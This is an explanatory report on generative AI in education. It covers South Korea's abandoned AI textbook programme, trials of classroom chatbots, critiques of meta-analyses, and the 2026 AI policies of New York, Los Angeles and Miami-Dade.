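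In January 2025, two months after sending out instructions for compulsory adoption, the ministry let each school decide whether to adopt the AI textbooks that year. Fifty days before term, schools still did not know what the subscriptions would cost or what legal status the textbooks would have (Asia Economy's *50 Days Until School Starts... AI Textbooks 'Lost Their Way'*).

### How much students used them

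About 37% of schools adopted the textbooks in the first semester, according to the news site Rest of World, cited in Slashdot's *South Korea Abandons AI Textbooks After Four-Month Trial*. Other reports put the share closer to 30%. In the city of Daegu it was 98.9%, against an average of 29.5% elsewhere, as 진 (2025) reports in *대구 AIDT 채택률 1위 '강제 논란'*. Baek Seung-ah, a Democratic Party legislator, argued that only pressure on schools could explain Daegu's rate, though an enthusiastic education office might also have persuaded them. Critics also claimed that the ministry was cutting special grants to regions with low adoption, which the ministry denied (Asia Economy's *If AI Textbook Adoption Rate Is Low, Special Support Cut?*).

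The auditors checked how much students in the participating schools used the textbooks between March and the end of May, roughly 60 school days. On average, 60% never logged in and 8.1% used a textbook on more than ten days. If these schools were of average size, that 8.1% was about 3% of all students in the grades concerned. Use was especially low in high schools, where 73% of first-year students never opened the English textbook.

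In July the auditors also surveyed 513 English and mathematics teachers, and 85.5% had never used the textbooks or had stopped using them. The most common reason, which 53% gave, was that they were just digital copies of the printed books and offered no great benefit. The ministry had identified the same weakness in the earlier digital textbooks two years before. Students and teachers also complained to Rest of World about technical faults, factual errors and extra work.

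In a survey run by publishers and their trade association, more than 75% of teachers who actively used the textbooks found them useful (Financial News' *75% of Teachers Who Used AIDT "Helpful for Classes"* (2025)). But teachers who don't find a product useful tend to stop using it, so a survey of active users will make almost any product look good.

The political crisis probably reduced use, since teachers had little reason to rebuild their lessons around a product that might soon disappear. But practice software often goes unused even without a crisis. In South Korea, 40% of students logged in over three months, close to the share who logged in to Khan Academy in Uttar Pradesh over a whole school year.

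### The change in the law

On August 4, 2025, the National Assembly passed a new version of the bill. The Democratic Party, which had drafted it, now also held the presidency. The law limits textbooks to printed books and e-books and excludes "learning support software using intelligent information technology", according to a Korea Herald report republished by AACRAO, an American association of college registrars. It took effect on August 14, just before the second semester.

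Schools could keep using the software, but without money from the regional education office, they would have to pay for it from their own budgets (Financial News). By September the share of schools using it had fallen to 19%, or 2,095 schools. Daegu's education office added 5.1 billion won to its budget for the software while other regions were cutting theirs.

Supporters of the law saw it as a necessary pause in a rushed project, while critics said it wasted large investments and damaged trust in government policy (Yoo, 2025, *Why halting South Korea's AI textbook project matters*). The low use was a good reason to stop paying for subscriptions nationwide, even if the software helped the students who used it.

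### Lawsuits and job cuts

Publishers began suing before the law changed. Chunjae and YBM challenged the ministry's decision to let schools choose whether to adopt the textbooks. In July 2026 the Seoul Administrative Court dismissed their case without ruling on its merits, and they are considering an appeal (이데일리, *'AIDT' 선택 도입 취소소송 1심 각하…발행사들 "항소 검토"*, 2026). In August the court dismissed another suit by Chunjae over the official subscription fee (박, *법원, 천재교과서 'AI 디지털교과서 이용료 고시' 소송 각하*, 2026).

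Two other cases are still open. In November 2025 publishers, teachers, parents and students filed a constitutional petition against the law, arguing partly that it broke the principle that people may rely on the government's word. Because a ruling could take two years or more, more than ten publishers sued the government in June 2026 for damages of about 200 billion won ($129 million). Hong (2026), in *AI textbook publishers sue government for damages, three years after policy launch*, explains that the damages case depends on whether the publishers lost money by relying on government policy and whether the state has to compensate them. The plaintiffs agreed to keep the suit quiet, apparently because they still sell to the ministry and its schools.

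Several publishers have cut staff. Visang spent 37% less on research and development in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier, and i-Scream Media spent 66% less, although sales and profits rose at both companies (박 (2026), in *AI교육 외치는 정부, 에듀테크는 푸대접*). Some of that fall was to be expected once the first textbooks were finished. But the cuts leave fewer people to improve the textbooks, and as of late November the government had offered the industry no new support.

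The ministry is now paying instead for textbooks that teach students about AI, in 16 subjects, with teachers as the authors. Schools will start using them in March 2028 (교육부's *인공지능(AI) 교과, 교원이 주도하여 교육자료부터 인정교과서까지 만든다* (2026)).

### Why the effect on learning is unknown

The audit measured logins and the surveys collected opinions, but neither compared the test results of students who had the textbooks with those of similar students who did not. Such a comparison would be hard now because the participating schools volunteered, and Rest of World's figures imply that about half dropped out after one semester.

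So few students used the textbooks regularly that even a good product would have barely changed a school's average. A gain of 0.2 SD for the 8.1% who did would have raised the average in participating schools by only 0.016 SD. A slight difference between the schools that volunteered and the rest could easily hide or mimic an effect of that size.

One semester is also a short time for teachers to change how they work, as Mooresville's slow progress with laptops suggests. A study that found no gain in South Korea's first semester would therefore have been weak evidence about the textbooks' effect by the third year. The low use is evidence against how the ministry introduced the textbooks, but it doesn't show that students who worked through them learned nothing.

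Before the Assembly voted, the publishers asked for another year. Hwang Geun-sik, chair of the textbook developers' committee, said lawmakers could decide on the textbooks' legal status after someone had verified that they worked (Asia Economy). He had an interest in delay, but he was right that the evidence should come first. By the same reasoning, the ministry should not have told publishers in 2023 that every school would have to adopt the textbooks. But another year of voluntary use would still have meant comparing volunteers with everyone else.

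The auditors have asked the ministry to run pilots before it introduces new types of textbook. Lee Bohm, a former adviser to Seoul's education office, would use AI for homework first and bring it into lessons later (Scroll.in). Even in early 2025, after making the textbooks voluntary, the ministry could have asked half of the schools that wanted them, chosen by lot, to wait a year. Most schools went without them that spring anyway.

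## Generative AI in schools and what trials have found

Students and teachers began using chatbots such as ChatGPT in late 2022, usually before their schools had decided anything about them. South Korea's government, by contrast, chose its software and then could not get most students to log in. Trials since 2022 show that chatbots improve the work students do with them. Results on unassisted tests are mixed, and some students have learned less than they would have without a chatbot.

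### Use without a decision

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free service on November 30, 2022. The Pew Research Center found that 13% of American teenagers had used it for schoolwork in 2023 and 26% in 2024. In 2025, the research organisation RAND found that 54% of American students and 53% of teachers of English, mathematics and science used AI for school. RAND asked about AI in general and Pew only about ChatGPT, so the increase from 26% to 54% probably exaggerates one year's growth.

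Teachers have much less control over chatbots that students use for homework than they had over calculators in class. In RAND's 2025 surveys, fewer than half of principals said their school or district had any policy or guidance on AI. Deming (2026) writes in *The education of an AI skeptic* that most classrooms either accept AI without clear guidelines or ban it with no realistic way to enforce the ban.

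Deming, an economist at Harvard, gives the example of a course at Brown University that supposedly banned AI. Students averaged 96% on a take-home exam. The professor then announced that the final would be in person and supervised, and the average fell to 49%. Many students had dropped the course by then, and the two exams were different, so the gap doesn't measure how much chatbots contributed. But a teacher can learn very little from a take-home mark like that.

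### Stanford's two reviews

Stanford University's SCALE Initiative keeps a collection of research on AI in schools. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys et al., March 2026) reported that only 20 of the more than 800 papers then in the collection gave strong causal evidence. None of those 20 papers tested AI tools that students in American schools used themselves. The collection had grown to 1,686 papers by the end of June, and in November Walker, Fesler and colleagues counted 52 strong studies in an updated review. Five of the 32 added studies looked at students' own use of AI in American schools.

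To find the new studies, the team had an AI model screen the papers for weaknesses such as uneven groups or unreliable tests. Stanford researchers then read 97 papers and accepted 32. The collection is mostly preprints, which researchers post before peer review, so it can miss work published elsewhere. Three of the original 20 studies appeared by 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and tested other kinds of AI.

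"Strong" here means that the comparison was fair, but the result can still be imprecise. The new studies include trials with 20, 22 and 24 participants. A simple comparison of 24 people has a margin of error of about 0.8 standard deviations either way, so the trial might miss an effect large enough to double a student's normal progress or wipe it out. Most of the new studies also took place in colleges, often over a single session.

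Fesler and colleagues found that students did better in mathematics practice, programming and writing while they had AI, but that results were mixed once they worked without it. *AI is in nearly every classroom* cites a similar finding from the OECD's 2026 *Digital Education Outlook* that gains often disappear and sometimes reverse when students lose access. The March review also concluded that chatbots built for teaching showed more promise than general ones, and that teachers who used AI spent less time preparing lessons. By November, the evidence on chatbot design was conflicting, and a new trial had raised doubts about how teachers' use of AI affects students.

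### Two chatbots in a Turkish high school

The March review's view of chatbot design relied heavily on a trial in Turkey, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025). About 1,000 high school students had four 90-minute mathematics sessions over a semester. In each, a teacher went over a topic, students worked through practice problems, and then they took an exam on the same material without help.

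During practice, some students had a plain chatbot that worked much like ChatGPT. Others had one instructed to give hints but not the answer. Teachers had given this chatbot the correct solution to each problem and the mistakes students commonly made. The table compares both groups with the remaining students, who had only their notes and textbooks.

| | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
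| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | No significant difference |

These are relative changes, so if students without a chatbot averaged 60 out of 100 on the exam, a 17% drop would mean an average of about 50 for those who had practised with the plain chatbot. Students in that group did not think they had learned less, though many had simply asked the chatbot for the answer.

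In the trial, students with a chatbot that gave hints more than doubled their practice scores but then did no better on the exam than classmates with a textbook. People often cite the trial as evidence for these chatbots, which did avoid the harm.

Both chatbots ran on GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in March 2023 that is now several generations old. Without the teachers' solutions, it solved only about half of these problems correctly. Current models rarely get school mathematics wrong, so a plain chatbot today would mislead fewer students with bad explanations, but it would also give them more correct answers to copy. The trial can't show which effect matters more, because the chatbot that gave hints also had the teachers' solutions, which made it more accurate.

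The exam came straight after the practice, so the results measure what students learned from one session rather than what they knew at the end of the year. All the students also attended the same school.

### Nigeria and Sierra Leone

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) describes a World Bank trial that used the same model very differently. First-year senior secondary students in Nigeria practised English after school for six weeks with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot then running on GPT-4. Teachers led the sessions and gave students starting prompts. A lottery decided which applicants could take part, and the rest had no extra lessons.

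The students in the programme finished 0.23 standard deviations (SD) ahead in English, enough to move an average student to about the 59th percentile. On the whole test, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, they were 0.31 SD ahead. The larger figure is less useful because it includes knowledge of AI, which students naturally gain from using a chatbot for six weeks.

The World Bank team equated the gains with one and a half to two years of ordinary schooling. That implies students in these schools normally gain only about 0.15 SD a year, so the comparison depends as much on the schools as on the chatbot. A bigger problem is that the programme added hours of English with a teacher present. Six weeks of the same sessions with good worksheets might also have raised scores, and the trial had no such group. The trial is therefore good evidence that the whole programme worked,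 but it does little to show how much the chatbot added. It is not among Stanford's 52 studies.

Google avoided the problem of extra hours in a 2026 trial in Sierra Leone. Walker and colleagues report that 1,423 students in grades 7 and 8 took part. For eight weeks, teachers in one group used Gemini's Guided Learning in half of their mathematics lessons. This mode leads students through a problem step by step. Students worked in pairs towards objectives their teacher had set and then discussed the work as a class. The other group had standard lessons.

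Students with Gemini finished 0.258 standard deviations ahead in mathematics. Mindspark produced a similar gain in Rajasthan's government schools but took more than eight times as long. Deming calls the Gemini gains huge. But pair work, clearer objectives and class discussion can help students without Gemini, and Google was testing its own product. An independent team could repeat the trial with a third group taught in the same way using printed problems.

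In both countries, the students who started ahead gained most, whereas in Maine weaker students gained more from ASSISTments. A chatbot that responds only when asked may suit students who already know enough to ask good questions, though two trials are too few to be confident of that.

### Students in American schools

Of the five new American studies, only two were randomised trials. One involved 58 high school students, who learned neuroscience either from a digital textbook or from Learn Your Way, a Google tool that rewrites textbook chapters for the reader and adds quizzes. Students who used the tool did better both immediately afterwards and three to seven days later. The result is encouraging, but a trial this small can easily overstate an effect, and nobody tested the quizzes separately from the AI.

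The other trial, by Oreopoulos and colleagues (2026), was much larger. It included 6,997 students in grades 6 to 8 at 20 schools, all of whom practised mathematics on the same software. Some also had an AI tutor that gave hints and explanations. Separately, the researchers required some students to answer three questions correctly in a row before moving on, while the others could move on more freely. This created four groups, with and without the tutor under each rule.

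Students with the AI tutor worked more slowly, answered fewer questions and did no better overall on a later test of what they had learned. With the strict rule, the tutor raised the share of correct answers on one item that students had practised, but not on the broader measure of learning. One favourable result among several may be due to chance, as with the reading program LeapTrack in the national software trial.

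The overall null result deserves more weight than most in this field. If the researchers assigned students individually and tested all of them, the margin of error would be about 0.05 SD, small enough to detect a modest gain. It would be wider if they assigned whole classes or lost track of many students. The slower pace may explain the result. If students learned 10% more from each question with a tutor but answered 10% fewer questions, the two effects would roughly cancel out.

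The measured benefit also depends on what students would otherwise have been doing. In Nigeria the alternative was no lesson, while the American students already had practice software that checked their answers. A district that has such software should expect a smaller gain from adding a chatbot than the one measured in Nigeria.

Two further studies looked at Coursemojo, an AI program that asks sixth-graders questions about what they read and comments on their writing. Students who used it scored about 8 points higher on Tennessee's state English test and 10.5 points higher on the Texas one than students in ordinary lessons, but in the Texas study the two groups' scores on a second reading test did not differ significantly. Neither study used random assignment, so some of the gain may be due to differences between the schools or teachers rather than the program.

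Only the last of the five studies is about chatbots that no school had introduced. Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) analysed 3.2 million student interactions with ALEKS, a mathematics platform used from fifth grade to college. Some of its problems are text that a student can paste into a chatbot, while others involve graphs, which were much harder to enter. After ChatGPT's release, older students working unsupervised spent less time than before on the text problems, relative to the graph problems.

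When students later worked under supervision, their odds of correctly answering the same kind of text problem fell by about 25% relative to the graph problems. For a problem that 70% of students used to solve, that would mean a fall to about 64%. The study is quite persuasive because any other change after 2022 could explain this result only if it affected text problems more than graph problems. It is also the closest thing to evidence on typical use, since these students decided for themselves how to use the chatbot, whereas researchers made that decision in the trials.

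### Getting an answer and getting an explanation

Walker and colleagues suggest that the results differ because some students have the chatbot produce the work, while others ask it to explain the material or comment on what they have written. In a trial with 211 American college students, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that those who studied an unfamiliar technical topic with AI knew more about it than those who used ordinary resources, both immediately and a week later. The gains lasted better among students who had mostly asked the AI for explanations than among those who had it draft their essays.

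This fits the Turkish and ALEKS results but doesn't prove the point, because students in that trial chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for explanations may have been more interested in the topic. A better test would randomly assign half of the students to use it only for explanations.

Students who use AI may also learn less because they spend less time studying. Barcaui (2025) had 85 Brazilian business students prepare a presentation with or without ChatGPT, then gave them a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT group did worse, but they had spent 3.2 hours preparing, compared with 5.8 hours for the others, and this difference alone may explain the result. Students who use the time they save for other homework may not learn less overall.

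The case for withholding answers has weakened since the Turkish trial. Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 199 American college students practice tasks with feedback from GPT-5. Students who first got encouragement and hints felt more encouraged and put in more effort, but did worse on the final test than those who got the correct answer and an explanation straight away. Hints may matter most when students are trying to avoid the work, and these paid volunteers had less reason to copy than teenagers with homework due the next day.

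In German secondary schools, Fütterer and colleagues (2026) added prompts about motivation and study methods to a chatbot running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The 241 students learned no more with it than with the plain version. A company's claim that its chatbot is "built for learning" is therefore a weak reason to buy it.

Software that chooses practice problems to suit each student is older than chatbots and has better evidence behind it. In a five-month programming course in Taiwan, all 770 high school students had the same GPT-4o tutor. For some of them, the software also chose each practice problem based on how they had been working, while the others went from easy problems to hard ones in a fixed order. Chung and colleagues (2026) report that the first group scored 0.15 SD higher on a certification exam taken without AI. Since everyone had the same tutor, the gain came from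 how the problems were chosen. Mindspark also adapts its problems to each student.

Students' opinions are a poor guide to whether chatbots help them learn. Kreijkes and colleagues (2026) had 344 pupils aged 14 and 15 in England study texts by using a chatbot, taking notes, or doing both. Pupils preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful, but those who used only the chatbot understood and remembered the least. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. A newer model would explain the texts better, but pupils who used only the chatbot would still not be writing their own summaries.

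### Teachers' time

The main evidence that AI saves teachers time comes from a randomised trial in England, *ChatGPT in Lesson Preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024). It involved 259 science teachers at 68 schools, who taught pupils aged 11 to 13. For ten weeks, one group prepared lessons for these pupils with ChatGPT and a guide to using it, while the other group prepared them without AI.

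Teachers with ChatGPT spent 25 minutes (31%) less per week on preparation than the other teachers, who must have spent about 80 minutes. Reviewers found no drop in the quality of the lesson plans. Over a 39-week school year, the saving would come to about 16 hours, far more than anyone has shown for learning management systems. But teachers reported their own hours and knew which group they were in, which may have slightly inflated the saving.

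The trial did not measure whether pupils learned as much from the lessons. *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, a Stanford brief, says that the value of the time saved probably depends on what teachers do with it.

In a later trial in Turkey, Sungu and colleagues (2026) gave teachers a GPT-4o chatbot for planning, tests, feedback and paperwork over one semester. The study included 193 teachers and 2,816 students in grades 5 to 12. Average exam scores did not change, but students whose teachers had the chatbot became less motivated and somewhat less confident. Scores fell among those whose teachers had been below average to begin with.

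In *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don't let the kids know*, Meltzer (2026) links lower motivation to students knowing that their teachers used AI. But nobody told the students in this trial, so hiding the use of AI is unlikely to solve the problem. The way teachers used the chatbot is a more likely cause. Most had it write teaching materials and made few changes, and worksheets that aren't adapted to the class may be duller. The trial did not test this explanation, and the result for weaker teachers comes from only part of the sample.

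Weaker staff have benefited from AI with a more limited role. In an American trial with 900 tutors and 1,800 students, Tutor CoPilot suggested what tutors might say next during online mathematics sessions. Wang and colleagues (2025) found that more students mastered the lesson's topic when their tutors had access to the tool, with the largest gains among students of inexperienced and low-rated tutors. Tutors still had to read each suggestion and decide whether to use it while a student waited, but checking a whole unit of AI-generated lesson materials takes more skill and is easier to skip.

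AI also helps with marking, but so far it has not clearly improved students' test results. At an American university, teaching assistants who saw AI suggestions gave nearly twice as much feedback on essays in the same time. Students wrote better revisions as a result but did not score significantly higher on a later test. In a trial with 874 American teachers who used ASSISTments, AI summaries of how a class had done led students to start and finish more assignments, but their results did not improve.

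### The audit of 14 meta-analyses

Meta-analyses give a much more positive picture of AI in education than Stanford's reviews do. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reports that all 39 meta-analyses of studies on the subject found substantial benefits. Patrick O'Neill, who teaches at Ivy Tech, a community college in Indiana, audited 14 of them. He checked how they had calculated their averages, then read a sample of the underlying studies.

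Many of those studies could not have shown whether AI helps students learn. In one, nursing students who spent three hours a week studying with an instructor and AI did better than students who had no study sessions. Another measured how anxious students felt after talking to a chatbot. O'Neill also found statistics that were mathematically impossible, references to papers that do not exist, and studies that cited work on generative AI from before the public could use it.

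Such errors would distort any average. A meta-analysis might combine ten sound trials with an average effect of 0.1 SD and five studies like the nursing one, each with an effect of 1 SD. If all fifteen counted equally, the average would be 0.4 SD, four times that of the sound trials alone.

O'Neill concluded that none of the 14 papers gave a valid basis for its claims, according to Code Acts in Education's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*. None had adequately checked for publication bias. He also told Barshay that two thirds of the calls for papers on AI in education had specifically invited research on its benefits, which would discourage researchers from submitting disappointing results. Other researchers have still cited the 14 papers more than 3,000 times.

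Beth Tipton, an expert on meta-analysis at Northwestern University, objects to asking whether generative AI in education is effective. She compares it to asking whether mathematics education is effective, which depends on how someone teaches it. Schools can't predict the effect of essay feedback, tutoring or chatbots that do the homework from an average that mixes all three.

O'Neill has not audited the other 25 meta-analyses. Reich, who hosted a webinar on the audit, says all of them are flawed. That may well be true, since they draw on the same literature, but the audit alone doesn't establish it.

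A journal has retracted one meta-analysis so far. Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University published it in May 2025 in *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*, a Nature group journal, and reported that ChatGPT improved students' learning, according to 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education*. The journal withdrew it almost a year later, after two Norwegian scholars complained. By then, other papers had cited it hundreds of times.

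Alyssa Lawson and colleagues had separately examined that paper and another meta-analysis of ChatGPT to see whether the students with and without ChatGPT had otherwise had similar teaching. Mostly they had not, or the studies gave too little detail to tell, so nobody could say whether ChatGPT or the lessons around it had made the difference. Reviewers of calculator research had found the same problem by 1982 in studies that also gave the calculator classes special materials.

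### Averages from better studies

O'Neill is now working on his own meta-analysis, and Barshay reports that the results of 44 well-designed experiments look much less favourable than the published averages. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, František Bartoš and coauthors used 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses to estimate that the average effect would be about 0.2 SD without publication bias.

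That would be a very good result for a school programme, but the correction accounts only for missing studies. It doesn't correct for studies that used a comparison group with no lessons, or that measured assisted performance instead of learning. Effects also varied enormously between studies. If the true effects of different uses were spread around 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, about a third of those uses would do harm.

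The same caution applies to mathematics, where Strohmaier, Bödefeld and Reinhold (2026) found an average effect of 0.31 SD in 15 studies. They plan to update the figure regularly as new trials appear, which should help because reviews in this field can be out of date by the time they are published.

Deming is more optimistic. In January 2026 he argued that AI without guidelines harms learning. He then read 75 studies, mostly randomised trials, for a podcast series, and judged 49 broadly positive, 16 mixed or null and 10 negative. Reading them changed his mind about whether AI can improve learning.

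To check for publication bias, he picked out the 14 studies whose researchers had definitely registered their plans before collecting data. Nine of these (64%) were positive, almost the same share as in the full set. He concluded that publication bias was not a serious problem.

That check is weaker than it looks, partly because with only 14 studies, the true share of positive results could be anywhere from about 39% to 84%. Registration also helps only if someone looks for the registered trials that nobody wrote up, as Bergman and Chowanajin did for messages to parents. Deming read studies that researchers had released, so both of his counts would miss a registered trial that was never released.

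Counting positive results also ignores their size, as it did with the television studies. Deming's main conclusion is still reasonable, and closer to Stanford's than the headlines suggest. He thinks AI can be an excellent tutor and critic for students who do their own thinking first, but that letting it think and write for them is bad. The trials support his warning slightly better than his claim about tutoring, because few have shown that students still know more months later.

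### Trials of models that no longer exist

Defenders of AI can fairly object that these trials tested old models. The Turkish and Nigerian students used GPT-4, and companies now release new models every few months. *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools* points out that a tool may have changed by the time researchers publish their results.

Better models should help most where older ones made errors. Current models are much less likely to misread a student's algebra mistake and give a useless hint. Improvement should help less where students let the chatbot do their work, since a more capable chatbot can do more of it. For example, graph problems were hard to enter when ChatGPT came out, but a student can now photograph one. Findings about how students spend their time are therefore likely to stay valid longer than findings about how well a chatbot explains fractions.

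Newer results from ordinary classrooms are coming. Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) announces independent evaluations of AI products that about 21,000 students in fourteen American states used in 2025–26. Accelerate, a nonprofit that funds research on tutoring, has promised to publish every result, and the companies and districts agreed to take part before they knew what the data would show, which removes one source of publication bias.

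The evaluations will compare students who used a product with similar students who did not, without random assignment. Keen users could therefore make a product look more effective than it is, as they can with older practice software. Accelerate's examples include a student in California who spent her free time on a language app instead of playing games.

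## AI restricted in New York and Los Angeles and supplied in Miami

On September 2, 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States announced restrictions on students' use of generative AI. New York City paused its use for a year for students up to eighth grade, and Los Angeles disclosed that it had already blocked it on all students' school devices. Miami-Dade, the third-largest district, had begun giving its high school students Google's Gemini chatbot in 2025. Accelerate points out that hardly any research existed on which AI tools help students learn. None of the three districts appears to have planned a study that could show whether it chose well. The closest evidence on removing a technology comes from school phone bans, which have had small effects on test scores.

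### New York's one-year moratorium

The moratorium covers nearly 600,000 students, about two thirds of the city's total, according to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2026). For the 2026–27 school year, it applies to all grades from the city's classes for two-year-olds through eighth grade, when students are about 13. Schools may not use software in which these children interact with generative AI. Students with disabilities keep their assistive technology, and children learning English keep their translation tools.

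The city is also switching off AI features in 38 products that schools already had, including Amira, a reading tutor used in 222 schools.

High schools have more freedom. Students on career courses may use AI tools under supervision, and up to 50,000 high school students, about 17% of the total, may join one of five pilots. Every high school student must also take two 45-minute lessons a year on how AI works and its risks. Companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, are banned in every grade. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons but not to grade.

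Mayor Zohran Mamdani and the schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, argued that children learn by struggling with hard problems alongside teachers and classmates. They also wanted to protect students' data. Mamdani said he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary and middle school students, except for research sponsored by companies that stand to profit (New York City Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, 2026).

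That is roughly right for randomised trials of AI that students use themselves. The large American trial of an AI tutor in grades 6 to 8 found no overall gain, and the trial that found a clear gain, in Sierra Leone, was Google's own. But the lack of evidence that AI helps is a better reason not to buy it than to expect it to harm students. The best evidence of harm comes from older students, including the Turkish high schoolers who practised with a plain chatbot. New York's strictest rule therefore applies to the ages researchers know least about, and it is defensible as caution.

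### What New York's pilots can measure

New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* gives the expected use of each pilot program.

| Program | What students do | Time per week |
|---|---|---|
| Quill | Read closely and support claims with evidence | 10–15 minutes |
| Edia | Practise mathematics with step-by-step coaching | 20 minutes |
| Brisk Teaching | Practise with texts or videos the teacher has chosen | 20–40 minutes |
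| Playlab | Use an AI application made for a particular assignment | 45 minutes, for two assignments a term |
| Intel AI-Ready Schools | Develop an AI solution to a community problem | One class period |

The district says it is developing "a limited evaluation plan" for these pilots. A coalition of teachers, parents, students and experts will advise on future policy and report in April 2027, before the school year ends.

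An effect from so little use would be hard to detect even in a good evaluation. American students who used Khan Academy for 10 to 15 minutes a week gained about 0.03 SD. If Quill had the same effect, a comparison of 10,000 students who have it with 10,000 who do not could barely detect it, because the margin of error would be almost 0.03 SD, and wider still if whole classes took part together. High schools also have to apply for the pilots, so the participating schools may be unusually keen. Accelerate's evaluations, which seem to include Quill, may provide more evidence.

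The moratorium is harder to evaluate because it began in every school at once. City officials have little hard data on how much schools used AI beforehand, and they declined to release the results of a survey on that use, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026).

Mamdani also promised strict standards for buying software, including a standard for effectiveness. The district currently reviews software only for data privacy and security, though it has committed to checking whether products work in future. That check will need to assess AI features separately. Accelerate cites a finding by EdReports, which reviews teaching materials, that evidence for an established product rarely applies to AI features added later.

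### How Los Angeles switched off access

Los Angeles Unified blocked generative AI before most parents knew about it, using filtering software to stop students from opening AI tools on district laptops and tablets. Staff explained the restriction on September 2, at the first meeting of a school board committee on AI. Dale reports in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* that the restriction surprised board members as well as parents. Members of the parents' group Schools Beyond Screens had come to call for a moratorium and had to change their speeches at the podium, including one who began by asking the district to act and then thanked it instead.

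*Three Years to Adopt, One Summer to Undo* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that the filter had been running since the school year began in August. Both cities' decisions became public on September 2, though many reports dated them to September 4. The district confirmed the block in an email to the news site K-12 Dive late on September 2.

Dale puts the number of students affected at about 378,000. Some other reports use enrolment totals, which reach 565,000 when they include independent charter schools and adult programmes.

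Previously, students aged 13 or over could use approved AI tools after a lesson on digital citizenship. The board had voted in June to limit screen time and set up the AI committee, but had not specified any limits on AI. District staff therefore blocked access before the committee had discussed it. Kelly Gonez, who chairs the committee, was surprised but broadly agreed with the decision, and did not expect the pause to be permanent.

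The district told K-12 Dive that it would keep the restrictions while it reviewed safeguards and the use of AI in teaching. Its chief academic officer, Pia Sadaqatmal, called AI "an emerging technology" and said the district wanted its decision to centre on teaching and learning. Neither explanation relied on research about learning.

Los Angeles has no pilots and does not seem to have planned an evaluation. Its filtering software can record how long students use each app, "to the second," according to one official. Those records could show whether students use their devices less, but not whether they learn more. The committee is due to meet until April 2027 and recommend a policy to the board.

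### Gemini in Miami-Dade

Miami-Dade blocked chatbots in 2023 because of worries about cheating and misinformation, but later supplied one to students. *How Miami schools are leading 100,000 students into the AI future* (2025), a *New York Times* article republished by WLRN, describes how the district's technology staff first spent months checking nearly a dozen AI tools for accuracy, privacy and fairness. Some staff posed as teenage hackers and tried to provoke racist or violent replies. The district chose Gemini partly because Google would not train its models on what students typed.

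High schools tried the Gemini chatbot in spring 2025, and the article said more than 105,000 students were getting access. *Partnering to power Miami's AI-ready future*, written for Google (Gomes, 2025), puts the number at 100,000. Both figures count students who can use Gemini, and South Korea's experience shows that far fewer may do so.

One English teacher, Maria Chirino, asked tenth-graders to write a paragraph on free will and then get feedback from Gemini based on her grading standards. The chatbot gave one student full marks and reported no major errors. Chirino still planned to grade the paragraphs herself and review the chatbot's assessments. She had found that students in an older class liked being able to rewrite their work at once instead of waiting a day or two. Faster feedback is an advantage, but only a later test without Gemini would show whether the students had become better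 writers.

The school board's main reason for supplying AI was that students will need it at work. Its members cited a presidential executive order, a White House plan and federal guidance on funding in Miami-Dade County Public Schools' *Developing Districtwide Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Schools* (2025), a proposal the board approved that August. They also wrote that AI can encourage deeper questions and improve creativity, but cited no study of either. Jorge Bulnes, principal of the school where Chirino teaches, said instead that many teenagers already used chatbots outside school and that schools had an obligation to help them.

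The board asked for guidance on when students may use AI, a review of the rules on misuse, and resources for families. It did so months after students had started using Gemini, and it did not ask anyone to measure learning. The staff had earlier checked carefully for safety, but those checks could not show whether students would learn more. In February 2026 the district added free SAT practice through Gemini for all high school students (Miami-Dade County Public Schools, 2026).

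Florida has since tightened the rules for every district. *Florida adopts classroom AI rules requiring parental permission* (Saunders, 2026) reports that the state's Board of Education approved a rule on September 16, 2026, requiring parents to opt in before their children use AI tools directly. The text the board voted on, the Florida Department of Education's *Internet Safety Policy*, gives districts until July 1, 2027 to adopt matching policies. Districts will have to review whether each tool improves student outcomes and report how much students use it, but a lack of studies "may not, by itself, preclude approval". Like New York, Florida bars AI that simulates friendship with students.

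### The campaign against AI in schools

New York's moratorium followed months of pressure from parents. In March 2026 the city's schools issued guidance that accepted AI for tasks such as brainstorming and translation. More than 1,500 parents, educators and advocates signed a petition to temporarily ban AI in schools. They cited the guidance's statement that the long-term effects on how children learn and think "are not fully understood" (News 12). In April protesters delivered a petition with more than 2,200 signatures to City Hall, according to Bamberger.

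The campaigners wanted a two-year moratorium. Haimson's *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI* lists their reasons, including privacy, creativity, critical thinking and the environment. Mamdani said a one-year policy would let the city assess the results and extend the moratorium if necessary. The campaigners called the policy a step in the right direction but objected to the high school pilots.

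Google had opened Gemini to school students of all ages in August (Jiang, 2026, *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students*). Districts that had not decided whether to allow AI now had to. Chicago dropped its plan to give high schoolers Gemini this year but kept an AI-assisted reading tool for younger children (Eng, 2026, *CPS scraps Google Gemini plan for high schoolers this year*). In October, Frederick County's school board voted 6–1 to restrict AI in all grades, weeks after introducing Gemini (TechSpot, 2026, *School district makes dramatic U-turn on AI*).

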